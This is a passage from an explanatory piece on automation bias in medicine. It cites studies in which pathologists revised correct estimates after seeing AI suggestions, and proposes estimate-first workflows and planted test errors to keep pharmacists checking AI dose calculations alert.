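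*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a similar experiment with numbers. Pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI and moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong judgement and 38, about 7% of all assessments, overturned a correct one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it was associated with larger errors.

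Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither shows how much the order matters. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, used AI as a first opinion for some doctors and a second opinion for others. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with ordinary reference sources.

Asking for an estimate first is useful mainly because software can compare it with the two models' answers. If the pharmacist enters 7.5 mL before seeing those answers, they can't discard the estimate unnoticed afterwards. If they then change it to 16.6 mL, the software can prompt them to identify which input was wrong. Collecting estimates would take too long for 10,000 calculations, but it is realistic for the hundred or so that software can't resolve.

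### Planting test errors

A hospital could also slip known errors into the pharmacist's queue. All of the experiments above tested people by showing them wrong answers, but none measured whether regular tests keep people alert. The closest evidence comes from the laboratory work on social loafing, in which people who expected feedback on their own performance stopped loafing.

Planted errors would at least measure whether staff notice wrong numbers, which an override rate can't do. If a hospital planted 50 errors and staff caught 30, the detection rate would be 60%, with an uncertainty range of about 45% to 74%. The errors should resemble those the hospital fears most, including wrong weights, outdated rules and tenfold slips. They should use invented patients, so that a dose nobody catches can't reach a real child.
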